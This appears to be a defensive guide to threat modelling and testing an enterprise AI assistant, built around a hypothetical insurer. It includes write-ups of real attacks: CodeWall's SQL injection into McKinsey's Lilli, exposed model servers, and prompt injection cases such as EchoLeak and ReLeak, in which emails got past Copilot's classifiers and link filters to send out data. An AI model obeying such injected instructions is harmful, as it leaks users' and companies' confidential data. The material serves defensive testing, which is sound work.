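Most diagrams assign each component a trust level based on who controls it. In a worked example from No Starch Press, the user's browser is a low-trust zone, the interface that receives requests is medium-trust, and the databases and the model are high-trust because they belong to the company.

Brauchler (2024) of NCC Group argues in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* that a model can be an asset, a control and a threat actor in the same system. It is an asset because its weights, its computing power or secrets in its prompt may be worth stealing. It is a control when the company relies on it to prevent harm, as in his example of a factory where a model shuts down production if it detects danger to life. It is a potential threat actor because of prompt injection. He therefore recommends that companies deny a model access to anything they would deny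 an attacker. The factory can still keep its model and add conventional checks that stop production when a known danger arises, whatever the model concludes.

In his 2025 talk, Brauchler turned this into a threat modeling exercise. The team replaces every model on the diagram with an attacker and works out what the attacker could do. For a more precise result, the team replaces only the models that receive untrusted data. At the insurer, an attacker in the model's place could read whatever the employee can read, send mail in the employee's name, change tickets and run scripts.

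The exercise follows a rule from NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* that a model deserves only as much trust as whoever wrote the least trusted text in its prompt. The appropriate level of trust therefore changes from one question to the next. When a handler asks how to book leave, the model may read only the staff handbook. When the same handler asks for a summary of a claimant's letter, the team should treat the model as if the claimant were operating it. The team should also distrust later steps, because an instruction in the letter can still influence the next answer if the summary stays in the conversation, and can affect a different employee's session if the assistant copies the summary into a ticket.

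Tracing trust in this way makes a team examine things it could skip with a component diagram. At the insurer, for example, the team has to check whether the model can still use the mailbox connector after reading a claimant's letter, and whose permissions the connector uses. NCC Group recommends that every tool call carry the authorisation of the employee using the assistant, and that the surrounding code supply this authorisation so that the model never handles it. This would stop a claimant's letter from reaching files that the handler cannot open, but those the handler can open would still be at risk.

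Hardly any useful assistant would satisfy Brauchler's recommendation. Claims handling consists largely of reading what outsiders have written and acting on it, so the insurer's model will have untrusted text in its prompt for most of the day. Brauchler accepts that a fully isolated model, which only takes in data and returns a response, is of limited use. His method is very good at finding the worst that could happen through each connection, but it doesn't estimate how likely that is, so the team needs another way to rank the results.

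### What the standard lists add

A team that works only from its own diagram will miss attacks it has never heard of. Three published lists can help, though each can also mislead.

STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised in the 1990s, is a list of six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (being able to deny an action), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. The team goes through all six for each element of the diagram. Repudiation is a problem at the ticketing tool, because if the assistant closes a ticket under a handler's name, the insurer may be unable to tell which of them did it. None of the six categories clearly fits the claimant's letter on its own, since the claimant is who they claim to be and has altered nothing. The team can see the threat only by following the letter through the model to a tool.

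MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of ways adversaries attack AI systems. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, arranges it by the stages of an attack. In September 2025 it contained 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one project with companies including Microsoft and JPMorganChase contributed more than 45 further techniques and sub-techniques, and that MITRE now updates the catalogue every month. The insurer's team would find entries on attacks it might not have thought of, such as collecting credentials through retrieval, planting false memories in an agent and sending data out through an agent's tools.

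MITRE labels a technique in ATLAS "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. A team with little time can begin with the realized techniques. But many companies never disclose attacks on their internal systems, so criminals may already be using some techniques with a lower label. No Starch Press notes that people without a security background can find it hard to relate ATLAS's stages to an AI system, and it regroups the techniques by the part under attack, such as data, model or supply chain.

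OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is much shorter. OWASP (2026) based the latest edition on the judgement of hundreds of experts and records of thousands of incidents. Prompt injection is first, disclosure of sensitive information second, and excessive agency third, up from sixth. Excessive agency means a model has more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires.

*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by Invicti, which sells security testing software, explains how OWASP ranked its list. The experts' vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and incident data for one quarter. The data came from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote and the data differed sharply in places. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten, and misinformation, which the experts placed near the bottom,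 would have been near the top.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that few successful injection attacks reach a public database because "teams fight injection hard". That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried injection. Another reason may be that vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in products that many customers use, so an attack on one insurer's own assistant would rarely appear in them. The high count for misinformation is a good reason for the insurer to reconsider the flood case.

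The ranking describes language-model applications in general, so the insurer should not adopt it as its own. The entries also fall into different categories in Microsoft's scheme, where prompt injection is a technique, disclosure of sensitive information is an impact, and excessive agency is a weakness. One malicious letter could involve all three, so a team that writes one threat for each OWASP entry may record the same attack three times without fully describing it. The team would do better to write the threats first and then use the list to look for gaps. The insurer also needs OWASP's separate top ten for agents, because its assistant can send mail and run scripts.

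### Four threats and their tests

The insurer's first threat model contains four threats. For each one, the team wrote down the assumption that made it seem unlikely, and the testers turned that assumption into a test.

| Threat | Assumption | Test |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider opens the assistant and asks for customers' medical reports | Outsiders cannot reach the interface without login | From outside, with no account, send a request to every address where the application responds |
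| An employee receives text from a file that they may not open | Retrieval respects document permissions | Put a marked, invented record in a restricted folder and ask about it from an account without access |
| A claimant hides an instruction in a letter, and the assistant emails a claims file to them | Only employees can put text before the model | Send a letter from outside, have a handler request a summary, and check the log for the letter's text |
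| A script that the model writes reads the application's credentials or contacts another server | Scripts run in isolation | Run harmless scripts that try to read a marked file outside the runner and contact a test server |

The login test has to cover both the chat window and the programming interface behind it, because the interface may accept requests without a password even if the window requires one. The permissions test needs a second round in which the testers remove an account's access to a document and ask again, because a search index may keep an old copy of the permissions.

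The third test is easy to misread. Suppose the letter contains an instruction to include a nonsense word in the summary, and the word does not appear. The testers might record a pass, but if the logged prompt contains the letter's text, an outsider has put text before the model and the assumption is false, even though the model did not follow the instruction that time. Further tests are needed to find out whether it can be made to follow such an instruction, and which tools it would then use. The team could have rejected this assumption without any test by completing the table of inputs.

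For the isolation test, the testers should write the scripts themselves and run them directly, because isolation should hold whatever a script contains. If they try to persuade the model to write the scripts, a refusal may keep them from discovering that the runner has no effective limits.

The four threats can also combine. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) criticise early risk assessments that list single threats without connecting them into a path from an entry point to a goal. They modelled a healthcare assistant by applying STRIDE to its data-flow diagram, adding entries from ATLAS and OWASP, and assigning the threats to eight security boundaries. They then drew an attack tree for each of three attacker goals, including leaking patients' records. Each path in a tree runs from preconditions to the execution of the attack, and the goal at the root determines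 the impact. An OR joins alternative ways to meet a condition, and an AND joins conditions that must all hold.

For the theft of credentials from the insurer, one such path is:

(a claimant's letter reaches the model OR an intruder takes over an employee's session), then (the model writes a harmful script AND the runner fails to contain it)

Keeping the letter from the model would still leave the stolen session as a route. Isolating the script runner properly would block both routes, so it deserves more attention than its place at the bottom of the list suggests. Nagaraja and Bahsi similarly found that many attacks on their healthcare assistant passed through a few shared points. Their assistant existed only on paper, so the result depends on how well they chose the branches.

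### Putting the threats in order

For very large systems, Microsoft suggests ranking threats by impact and using likelihood to choose the response, with automatic controls for frequent failures and human review for rare, severe ones. It considers the traditional ranking, impact multiplied by likelihood, misleading at that scale because something that occurs once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day.

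If the insurer's staff ask 5,000 questions a day, a one-in-a-million accident will happen about once in 200 days. Likelihood is therefore a reasonable guide to accidents inside one company, but a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker who finds the one letter in a million that works can send it again. Standard severity scores may not help much either. Nagaraja and Bahsi cite earlier work in which the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws, barely distinguished between individual attacks on language models, and they score whole attack paths instead.

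For a first model, the insurer can rank threats by impact and then by how little evidence supports each assumption. The claimant's letter comes first because it could lead to medical reports leaving the company, and the assumption against that is already doubtful. The script runner is next because its isolation depends on a setting that nobody has checked. Document permissions come third. The insurer reviews them every year, but with 200,000 documents, some could easily be wrong. Login comes last because an outside firm tested it in the spring. The assistant did not exist then, so the test did not cover its interface. Checking that would take the testers perhaps an hour.

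## Testing the ordinary software around the model

The hypothetical insurer ranked an outsider without a login last among its four threats, but testers usually try attacking without a login first. Most of an internal deployment is ordinary software, such as web pages, databases and login systems, and its typical defects have been known for decades. Checking for these defects takes little effort, and an intruder who finds one may not need to deceive the model.

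### The usual defects

A web application takes requests at endpoints, which are addresses that each handle one task, such as returning search results or saving a setting. The chat window relies on many endpoints that employees never see, and any endpoint that doesn't require a login is open to anyone who knows its address. That address may be in the project's documentation, because many development tools generate a page that lists every endpoint and what it accepts.

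CodeWall, the security firm that tested McKinsey's assistant Lilli, reported both mistakes at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in March 2026. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse*, BCG had published documentation for 372 endpoints, most of which required a login. One that didn't, an internal tool for analysts, would run any database query a visitor sent. Its database account could change data as well as read it.

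Testers also often find passwords and keys in program code. If the code runs in a browser, every visitor downloads the secret with the page. CodeWall's *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform* describes an AI agent that found a working username and password this way within 18 minutes. The agent then found a database injection flaw and a log of 36,869 login tokens, each of which would let its holder act as an employee for up to a year. Thieves also want keys to rented models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for these keys and victims with fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands.

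Some applications check that a user is logged in but not whether that user is allowed to see the requested record. An employee can then open a colleague's chat history by changing the identifier in a request. Testers report this as broken object-level authorisation, or by the older term insecure direct object reference (IDOR). They also look for outdated libraries, which are ready-made code with flaws that newer versions have fixed.

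CodeWall attributes the return of these defects to faster releases. AI coding tools let teams release in weeks what once took quarters, while many companies commission a manual penetration test only once or twice a year. This explanation is plausible, though it suits CodeWall's business of selling continuous testing. Another likely reason is that many assistants begin as experiments and receive real documents before anyone reviews their security. Reviewers may then spend their time on the model because it is the unfamiliar part.

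The two cases are weak evidence of how common the defects are. CodeWall picked BCG and Bain because it expected them to resemble McKinsey, and because it is looking for customers, it has little reason to publish its failed attempts. CodeWall says both companies fixed the problems within about two days.

### The Lilli case

McKinsey launched Lilli, its internal AI platform, in 2023. More than 43,000 employees can use it to analyse documents and search the firm's research, and they send it over 500,000 prompts a month. *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, published by CodeWall, reports that CodeWall's autonomous agent started with a domain name and no login on 28 February 2026 and could read and write the entire production database within two hours. Paul Price, CodeWall's founder, told The Stack, a technology news site, that the attack used $20 of model time.

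The agent first found public documentation for over 200 endpoints, 22 of which required no login. One of the 22 saved users' searches to the database and was vulnerable to an unusual kind of SQL injection.

A request to an endpoint like this contains pairs of field names and values, such as "query" and "haulage contracts". CodeWall says Lilli protected the values with parameterised queries but copied the field names straight into the database command. This flaw is easy to overlook because field names normally come from the developers' own web page. But someone who sends a request directly to the endpoint can put anything in the field names.

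In *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, D'Angelo points out that parameterised queries protect values but not the names of tables and columns. The usual fix is to accept only field names on a fixed list. D'Angelo co-founded Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications.

The agent noticed the flaw because the database's error messages repeated its field names word for word. Over 15 attempts, it used these messages to work out the structure of the command, until live data came back. CodeWall also ran ZAP, a widely used open-source scanner, which missed the flaw. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (Kiledjian, 2026) explains that most testing tools and methods concentrate on values. Price said that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration tests had missed the flaw for more than two years. McKinsey's public statement neither confirms nor denies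 this.

The agent could read individual employees' search histories by combining the injection with a cross-user flaw. CodeWall documented 27 findings in all and emailed McKinsey on 1 March. The next day McKinsey closed the open endpoints, took a development environment offline and blocked public access to the documentation. CodeWall published its account on 9 March.

### Changing the assistant's instructions

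Lilli's system prompts were in the same database. Reading them would do limited harm if they contained no secrets. Write access is much more serious, because an intruder who changes a prompt can influence the answers every user receives. The intruder could make Lilli's advice on an acquisition understate a risk, for example, or insert confidential details into text that consultants later send to clients. The consultants would have little reason to suspect the answers, since they came from their own firm's tool.

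Such a change can also bypass the checks a company applies to its software. Developers normally review new code before release and keep the old version, but a prompt in a database can change immediately, without a release. D'Angelo notes that the attacker doesn't have to trick the model, because the surrounding system supplies the altered instructions. The same applies to retrieval settings and the rules that decide which model answers a question. The threat model should therefore include stored prompts as assets, and testers should find out who can change them.

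CodeWall wrote that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian considers this too absolute, since some companies log changes to their databases or keep earlier versions of their settings. CodeWall also does not report changing any prompt, so it inferred the danger from the access it says it had. One retelling, DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026), refers to 95 writable system prompts, but CodeWall gave 95 as its count of configurations, in an entry covering both prompts and model settings.

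### What CodeWall reached, and what it read

CodeWall listed 46.5 million chat messages, 3.68 million document passages used for retrieval, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts among the accessible data. McKinsey (2026) responded on 11 March that it had fixed the issue within hours. Its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

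Both accounts could be true. Kiledjian distinguishes between data an intruder could have reached, data the intruder opened and data the intruder took. CodeWall's figures mostly describe the first, while McKinsey's investigation looked for evidence of access. A database query can return the number of rows in a table without returning their contents, so the agent could have counted 46.5 million messages without reading any. CodeWall published no screenshots or other evidence that would settle this. Kiledjian also questions the two-hour figure because this kind of injection usually extracts data slowly, though he accepts that detailed error messages may have sped it up.

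McKinsey's statement is also narrow, since it does not mention employees' data or the system prompts, and an investigation can only find access that left a trace. The search histories are the hardest to reconcile with the statement because a consultant's searches could easily name a client, though the agent may have opened only a few harmless ones.

The flaw almost certainly existed, because McKinsey confirmed it. Price also says McKinsey's staff read and amended CodeWall's post before the two sides agreed on a publication date. That makes outright invention unlikely, but doesn't mean McKinsey endorsed the figures. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* describes the exposure as alleged and lists CodeWall's post as the only report.

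Permission is also disputed, as it was later between Cathedral and Anthropic. Price regards McKinsey's disclosure policy as explicit authorisation to test within its guidelines, and DHInsights describes the attack as part of McKinsey's disclosure programme. Kiledjian replies that nobody has publicly confirmed that the programme covered Lilli's production system. He also objects to CodeWall's claim that the agent itself suggested the target. Price told The Stack that he had asked a model for high-profile organisations with public disclosure guidelines, so a person set at least the criteria.

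A company that commissions its own test can avoid much of this argument by asking the testers for separate counts of the records they could reach, opened and copied. It should then check those counts against its own database logs.

### Model servers that the company runs itself

A company that hosts its own model also needs a model server, a program that loads the model and answers requests. Ollama, a popular model server, by default accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, and its local interface has no login. If an administrator opens it to the internet, strangers can use, add, or copy models.

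This can happen by accident. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, warns that Ollama's own example for Docker, a tool for packaging software, makes the server reachable from other machines. Docker also routes traffic around ufw, a common Linux firewall, so an administrator may think a firewall rule has closed the server when it is still open.

Counts of exposed servers vary widely. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* recorded 175,108 Ollama hosts over 293 days, whereas Cornelißen reports that the security firm Rapid7 found 7,675 open ones on 10 November 2026. Much of the gap is probably because SentinelLABS counted every host it saw during the period, including the 36% it saw only once. It put the persistent core at 23,000. Both figures count servers rather than companies, and 56% of SentinelLABS's hosts were on telecom networks that include home connections.

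Other kinds of AI software are exposed as well. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had a login check at the web level. The search company Censys found that the number of AI tools exposed to the internet had grown by more than 60% in nine months (Underhill, 2026, *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*).

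Rapid7 saw traces of outside access on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers it examined (54.8%). The traces included models from unfamiliar addresses and model names that looked like markers left by a scanning program. On 55 servers, model names contained encoded paths to files such as password lists, although this does not prove that anyone obtained the files. Rapid7 checked only the lists of models, and a visitor can delete an entry, so a list without such traces doesn't prove that nobody got in.

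*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy model servers that Lenhard's company, Vectoral, put online in late October to collect data for its fraud-detection product. The first malicious request came within five hours. The decoys received 426,832 requests in four weeks, roughly three quarters of which only checked what was on the server, such as which models were installed. Only about 6% of the addresses ever sent a request for a model to generate anything. If an engineer opens a server to the internet for one afternoon's test, someone could therefore find it and add it to a list of exposed servers.

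The harm depends on what else the server can reach. In SentinelLABS's data, 48% of hosts advertised support for tools, though this doesn't show that anyone had connected one. Rapid7 found embedding models, which turn text into numbers for searching, on 28% of its servers and suspects that many of these support retrieval from internal documents.

### Flaws in serving software and gateways

Adding a password or key may not protect every endpoint. On 9 November 2026, Chaudary tested vLLM, another model server, with an access key set (*Self-Hosted LLM for Sensitive Data*, 2026). The main chat endpoint refused a request without the key, but a second endpoint accepted the same request. A page of operating statistics was also open. He blocked access to both by placing a proxy in front of the server and configuring it to forward requests only to approved endpoints.

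Updating the software helps with known flaws. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) describes a flaw that let callers without a login exhaust the server's memory, which could make an assistant unavailable. *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (ThaiCERT, 2026) describes another, in which a malformed model file makes Ollama read memory it should not, possibly exposing sensitive data. Ollama 0.17.1 fixed this flaw, but many operators are slow to update. In an undated sample of 4,400 exposed Ollama servers, Malware Patrol found that only about 7% were running the latest stable release.

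Sometimes no update is available to fix a flaw. In February 2026 Orca Security, a cloud security company, reported flaws in SGLang, a server for large models. They came from SGLang's use of pickle, a Python format that can store instructions for rebuilding an object as well as data. A program that loads a pickle file carries out those instructions, so anyone who can send one to the server may be able to run code on it. Attackers could exploit two of the flaws over a network, but only on installations with certain optional features switched on. The maintainers did not respond to Orca or to CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws.

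On 30 July CERT/CC published six more unpatched flaws in SGLang, though it noted that the maintainers had begun to replace pickle. One endpoint revealed the server's access keys if the operator had set only the administrator's key. Another flaw let an attacker copy the model's weights if the operator had set no keys. CERT/CC advised companies to keep the server off untrusted networks and disable unused endpoints.

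Switching products may not remove the problem. *Copy-paste vulnerability hits AI inference frameworks at Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft* (Sharma, 2025) reports that researchers at Oligo Security found the same unsafe pattern in several companies' model servers, where it had spread through code that developers copied from one project to another.

Gateways need similar attention. A gateway such as LiteLLM passes an application's requests to several model providers and holds the keys for them, so one break-in can expose every key. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that decoys run by the security firm Wiz recorded attackers stealing credentials and mining cryptocurrency. Some of the attacks were on MCP servers, which connect models to tools. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes similar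 attacks that Microsoft examined on exposed AI systems, including some where the attackers tried to keep their access. A company that rents its models may still have a gateway to test.

### What to inventory and test

The inventory should cover these items, including staging copies and servers that someone set up for a trial:

- every web address, proxy and tunnel that leads to the system
- every endpoint, documented or not, with a note of who should be able to use it
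- every database, and what the application's account may read and change
- the places that hold system prompts, retrieval settings and permissions
- keys and passwords, and the systems they open
- model servers, gateways and libraries, with their versions

Testers need more than the project team's list of the system's parts, because the parts the team forgot are the most likely to be open. Testers can compare the list with a network scan, the source code and the company's cloud bills.

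They then test without an account, first from outside the company's network and again from inside it:

1. Look for public documentation, and search the code that the browser downloads for passwords and keys.
2. Send a harmless request to every endpoint and record which ones answer. The documentation may omit some, so the testers should take the list from the source code if they have it.
3. Try every route on the model server and gateway with the access key set, since the chat route may be the only one that checks it.
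4. Repeat the network checks over IPv6 and on other ports. Cornelißen cautions that a request that times out doesn't prove that a server is closed.

The next tests need two ordinary accounts with different rights:

1. Create a conversation and upload a marked file with the first account, then request both by their identifiers from the second. Do this at every endpoint that accepts an identifier.
2. On a staging copy, test field names and sort settings for injection as well as values, and see what the error messages reveal.
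3. Try to read and change system prompts, retrieval settings and other users' permissions.
4. Check whether the application's own database account can change the prompts. An administrator can look this up in a minute, without any attack.
5. Compare software versions with published flaws, including those that have no patch yet.

Some reports show that the testers examined only the chat interface. These reports contain no evidence beyond prompts and replies, list no endpoints, and describe tests from only one account. They name the model but not the server or gateway version, and most of their recommendations are changes to the system prompt. A report that finds no flaws in the ordinary software can still be sound if it lists the endpoints and accounts tested and the attacks that failed.

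## Testing what the system reads: document permissions and planted instructions

Even when every endpoint requires a login, a company's AI assistant can show a claims handler a colleague's sick note or follow an instruction in a claimant's letter. Both problems arise from the documents the assistant retrieves. Read permissions on a document determine which employees may receive its text, and write permissions determine who can put text in front of the model. NVIDIA's red team, which has assessed dozens of AI applications, counts weak permissions on retrieval sources among its three most significant findings. The other two are replies that load outside content, which attackers use to steal data, and applications that run model-written code.

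### How an index loses permissions

Retrieval seldom opens the original files. A program reads them in advance, splits them into passages and copies the passages into an index, usually with numbers that represent their meaning, so that a question about sick leave can match a passage about absence from work. When an employee opens the original, the document store checks whether they have permission. When the application reads the copy, it makes the same check only if its developers have built one. The application therefore has to keep an access list for each passage and apply it to every question.

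NVIDIA commonly sees this go wrong in three ways. The permissions on the original documents may be wrong, and the index then copies the mistake. The index may fail to reproduce correct permissions, often because the program that fills it uses one access token that can read everything. A correct change may also reach the index late. If the insurer's HR department restricts access to a folder at nine in the morning and the index updates overnight, the assistant can quote from that folder all day.

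An auditor can find wrong permissions on the originals by comparing the settings with company policy, without using the assistant. To detect a token with access to everything, the auditor can ask the same question from two accounts with different rights. The insurer plans a second round of tests after withdrawing an account's access, which will reveal any delay in the change taking effect. NVIDIA also advises reviewing how the application gets its authority to read documents. If the application passes on the employee's own authority and the document store checks it on every request, the copies matter much less, though searches will probably be slower.

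Some developers let restricted passages into the prompt and instruct the model not to reveal them to the wrong people. ZenML's *Security Learnings from LLM Production Deployments*, a software vendor's summary of a talk by a member of NVIDIA's red team, warns that someone will be able to extract anything the model sees. Testers should therefore record a leak whenever a passage the user isn't allowed to see reaches the prompt, even if the model refuses to reveal it. The refusal itself can also leak information. If the assistant declines to discuss redundancies in the Leeds office but finds "no information" about redundancies in York, an employee in Leeds could infer that the system holds documents about redundancies there.

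Logs and saved conversations can also contain text from the indexed documents. The speaker in ZenML's summary had built a retrieval system over personal notes, including notes from job interviews. The model service logged every prompt and response, so anyone with access to the logs could read about the candidates. After a permissions test, it is worth searching the logs and saved conversations for the marked text to see who else could find it.

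### Old sharing mistakes become searchable

An assistant can enforce every permission and still expose documents that nobody meant to share. Suppose an HR officer at the insurer shared a salary spreadsheet through a link that anyone in the company could open, but sent the link to only two people. The spreadsheet stayed private for years because nobody else had the link. ZenML calls this sharing "by obscurity" and describes retrieval as "shockingly good at search". Once the index includes the spreadsheet, any employee who asks what team leaders earn may get an answer from it.

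The permissions mistake belongs in the assistant's test report because it did little harm until the company launched the assistant. The supplier could fairly say that its product did what the permissions allowed, and the mistake has to be corrected by someone who manages the document store.

Testers need to search the real documents separately to find these mistakes, because the marked documents are in folders whose settings they have already checked. Using an account with few rights, they ask about pay, illnesses, passwords, lawsuits and redundancies. They note the titles and locations of whatever comes back, and the owner of each document opens it to judge whether it should have been visible. Finding nothing is only weak evidence that the permissions are correct, because the result depends on which questions the testers thought of.

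### The insurer's 240 pairs

The permissions threat at the insurer was that the system would give an employee text from a file they aren't allowed to open. The testers choose eight roles, including claims handler, finance clerk, HR officer and temporary worker, and get an account for each. They then place 30 invented documents, each containing a different nonsense word, in folders around the company. This gives 240 combinations of role and document.

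Before they start, the testers should get the correct result for every pair from the managers who own the documents. If they take it from the current settings instead, they will count any mistake in those settings as correct. According to the managers, the assistant should allow 90 of the pairs and refuse 150.

The testers then ask about each document from each account and search the retrieved passages in the log for the nonsense word. Retrieval gives the model only the passages that match best, so a document can be absent because others matched better, which looks the same as a correct refusal. The testers therefore use the 90 allowed pairs to check whether each question can retrieve its document. A question that retrieves a personnel record for the HR officer is a fair test when asked from the temporary worker's account, but if it retrieves the record for nobody, the testers need a better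 question before they count any refusals.

Nine of the 150 forbidden pairs leak. Eight come from one folder, which holds four of the marked documents, all medical reports. The finance clerk and the temporary worker can each retrieve all four, because an administrator opened the folder to a group called "claims support" without noticing that the group included both roles. In the ninth case, the testers had moved a personnel record from an open folder to a restricted one, and the index still had the old folder's permissions.

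Dividing nine by 150 gives a leak rate of 6%, but this is a poor guide to the insurer's 200,000 real documents, because the testers would have got a higher rate by putting more of their documents in the medical folder. The testers' report should instead contain two findings, one for each root cause. For the group setting, the useful numbers are how many real reports are in the folder and how many people are in the group, for example 12,000 reports and 340 people. An administrator can look up both without opening a report.

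The late update caused only one leak, but it could be the more serious design fault. It affects every document whose permissions change, including when the insurer suspends an employee and withdraws their access that afternoon.

The 141 correct refusals are reassuring only about the folders in the test. Testing thirty documents in thirty folders with the same settings would mostly repeat one test, so the testers should choose folders with different kinds of permission settings, such as inherited rights, personal exceptions and company-wide links.

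### Who can write to the sources

NVIDIA's other serious concern about retrieval is that too many people can add documents to the data the assistant searches. If it searches a user's mailbox, anyone who knows this can add one by emailing the user. In TechTarget's *Nvidia AI security architect discusses top threats to LLMs* (2024), NVIDIA's Richard Harang points out that planted text may take effect only later, when a different user's question retrieves it.

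An attacker can corrupt the assistant's answers on one subject with planted text that contains no instructions. If a repair firm sends the insurer a document with an inflated hourly rate and calls it the approved rate, the assistant might repeat the figure to every handler who asks. A filter for injected instructions would not flag the document. ZenML's summary also covers documents that attackers write to match particular questions, and NVIDIA warns that such narrow targeting makes an attack extremely difficult to detect.

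The insurer's team has already listed who may have written the text in each input. The testers check the list by trying to add harmless marked text through every route: an email from outside, a ticket submitted through the web form, an uploaded repair estimate, and a shared page edited from the account with the fewest permissions. They then ask the system a related question and look for the marked text in the logged prompt.

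Testers should also plant instructions in short fields that people don't usually think of as documents, such as file names and calendar titles. *From the AI Red Teaming Diary* (Nastaj, 2025) describes a test at a bank whose staff could create their own assistants. The bank's restrictions blocked a harmful instruction when Nastaj put it in the field meant for instructions, but not when he put it in the assistant's name, because the application copied the name into the system prompt. Nastaj works for SecuRing, which sells such tests.

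The insurer cannot close all these routes, because its handlers need the assistant to read outside mail. NVIDIA suggests partial measures, such as keeping outside mail as a separate source, letting users limit a search to colleagues' documents, and maintaining a tightly controlled set of documents for subjects like HR. These measures also need testing, because when a handler saves a claimant's letter to a shared folder, the document store may record the handler as its author. A search limited to colleagues' documents would then include the letter.

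### How a reply can carry data out

An attacker who wants to steal data needs a way to receive it. NVIDIA's finding on active content concerns chat windows that display images and links in the model's replies. To show an image, the browser requests it from the address in the reply, and whoever runs the server can read that full address in its log. An injected instruction can therefore make the model add private data to the end of an image address, and the browser sends the data off as soon as the reply appears. A link works the same way, except that someone has to click it.

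The security researcher Johann Rehberger published this method in mid-2023, and NVIDIA's team still finds new applications that are vulnerable to it. The team recommends that companies load images only from a list of safe sites, show a link's full address before opening it, or strip addresses and formatting from replies. As a last resort, it suggests switching off all active content. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), Amazon fixed a flaw of this kind in its assistant Amazon Q for Business by no longer displaying links. This is a strong fix, but it also removes the clickable references that careful employees use to check answers.

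The list of sources under a reply can be dangerous even if the model behaves perfectly. Nastaj tested an application that searched the internet and showed the titles and descriptions of the pages it had used. The application did not neutralise code in these fields, so a script in a page's title ran in the user's browser, a flaw that testing the model alone would have missed. He showed the client that such a page could steal the token that kept a user logged in and use it to take over the account.

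### EchoLeak

In 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that an outsider could use a flaw they named EchoLeak to take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee one email, which the employee did not have to open. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains that the email waited in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about something related. The email was long and covered many ordinary subjects, such as onboarding and leave, to make this likely. Copilot retrieved the email along with company documents and followed its instruction to put the most sensitive information it could find into an image address. The employee's browser then sent the information out.

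Microsoft had safeguards along this route, and the researchers got past all of them:

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A classifier that should keep injected instructions from the model | The email was worded as advice to its human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| Removal of outside links and images from replies | The code missed an alternative way of writing them |
| A list of sites from which the browser may load images | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch any address it received |
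| References to the sources of an answer | The email told its reader never to refer to it |

*EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, also stresses that a Microsoft service fetched the stolen data on Copilot's behalf. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported that no customers were affected.

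Copilot had a flaw of the same type before EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* describes one from February 2024, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. The victim had to click that link, whereas EchoLeak required no click. Microsoft fixed the earlier flaw in July 2024.

Ravia thinks the underlying problem needs its own name, "LLM scope violation". In such a violation, text from an untrusted sender makes the model use data the sender could not have read. Aim Security, now part of Cato Networks, sells a defence against this, so it benefits from calling the problem new. The idea is still useful to testers, because it lets them judge an attack by where the data went rather than how the email was worded.

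To Ravia's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. That is probably true, but customers had some influence over the damage. The attacker could extract only what Copilot could access on that employee's behalf, so every overshared folder increased the possible loss.

### ReLeak and other cases from 2026

On 3 December 2026, the same research team published three more ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with an unread email. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as successors to EchoLeak. As before, the email has no effect until the employee makes an ordinary request and Copilot retrieves the email. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that the data leaves through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. It also reports that a documented block on outgoing traffic from Copilot's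 sandbox, the isolated space where code runs, failed.

Microsoft closed the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and neither company knows of any customer who was affected. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports the researchers' conclusion that "too little progress has been made" in the year since EchoLeak. That conclusion could help Cato sell its products, but it is hard to dispute that Copilot had the same kind of flaw again.

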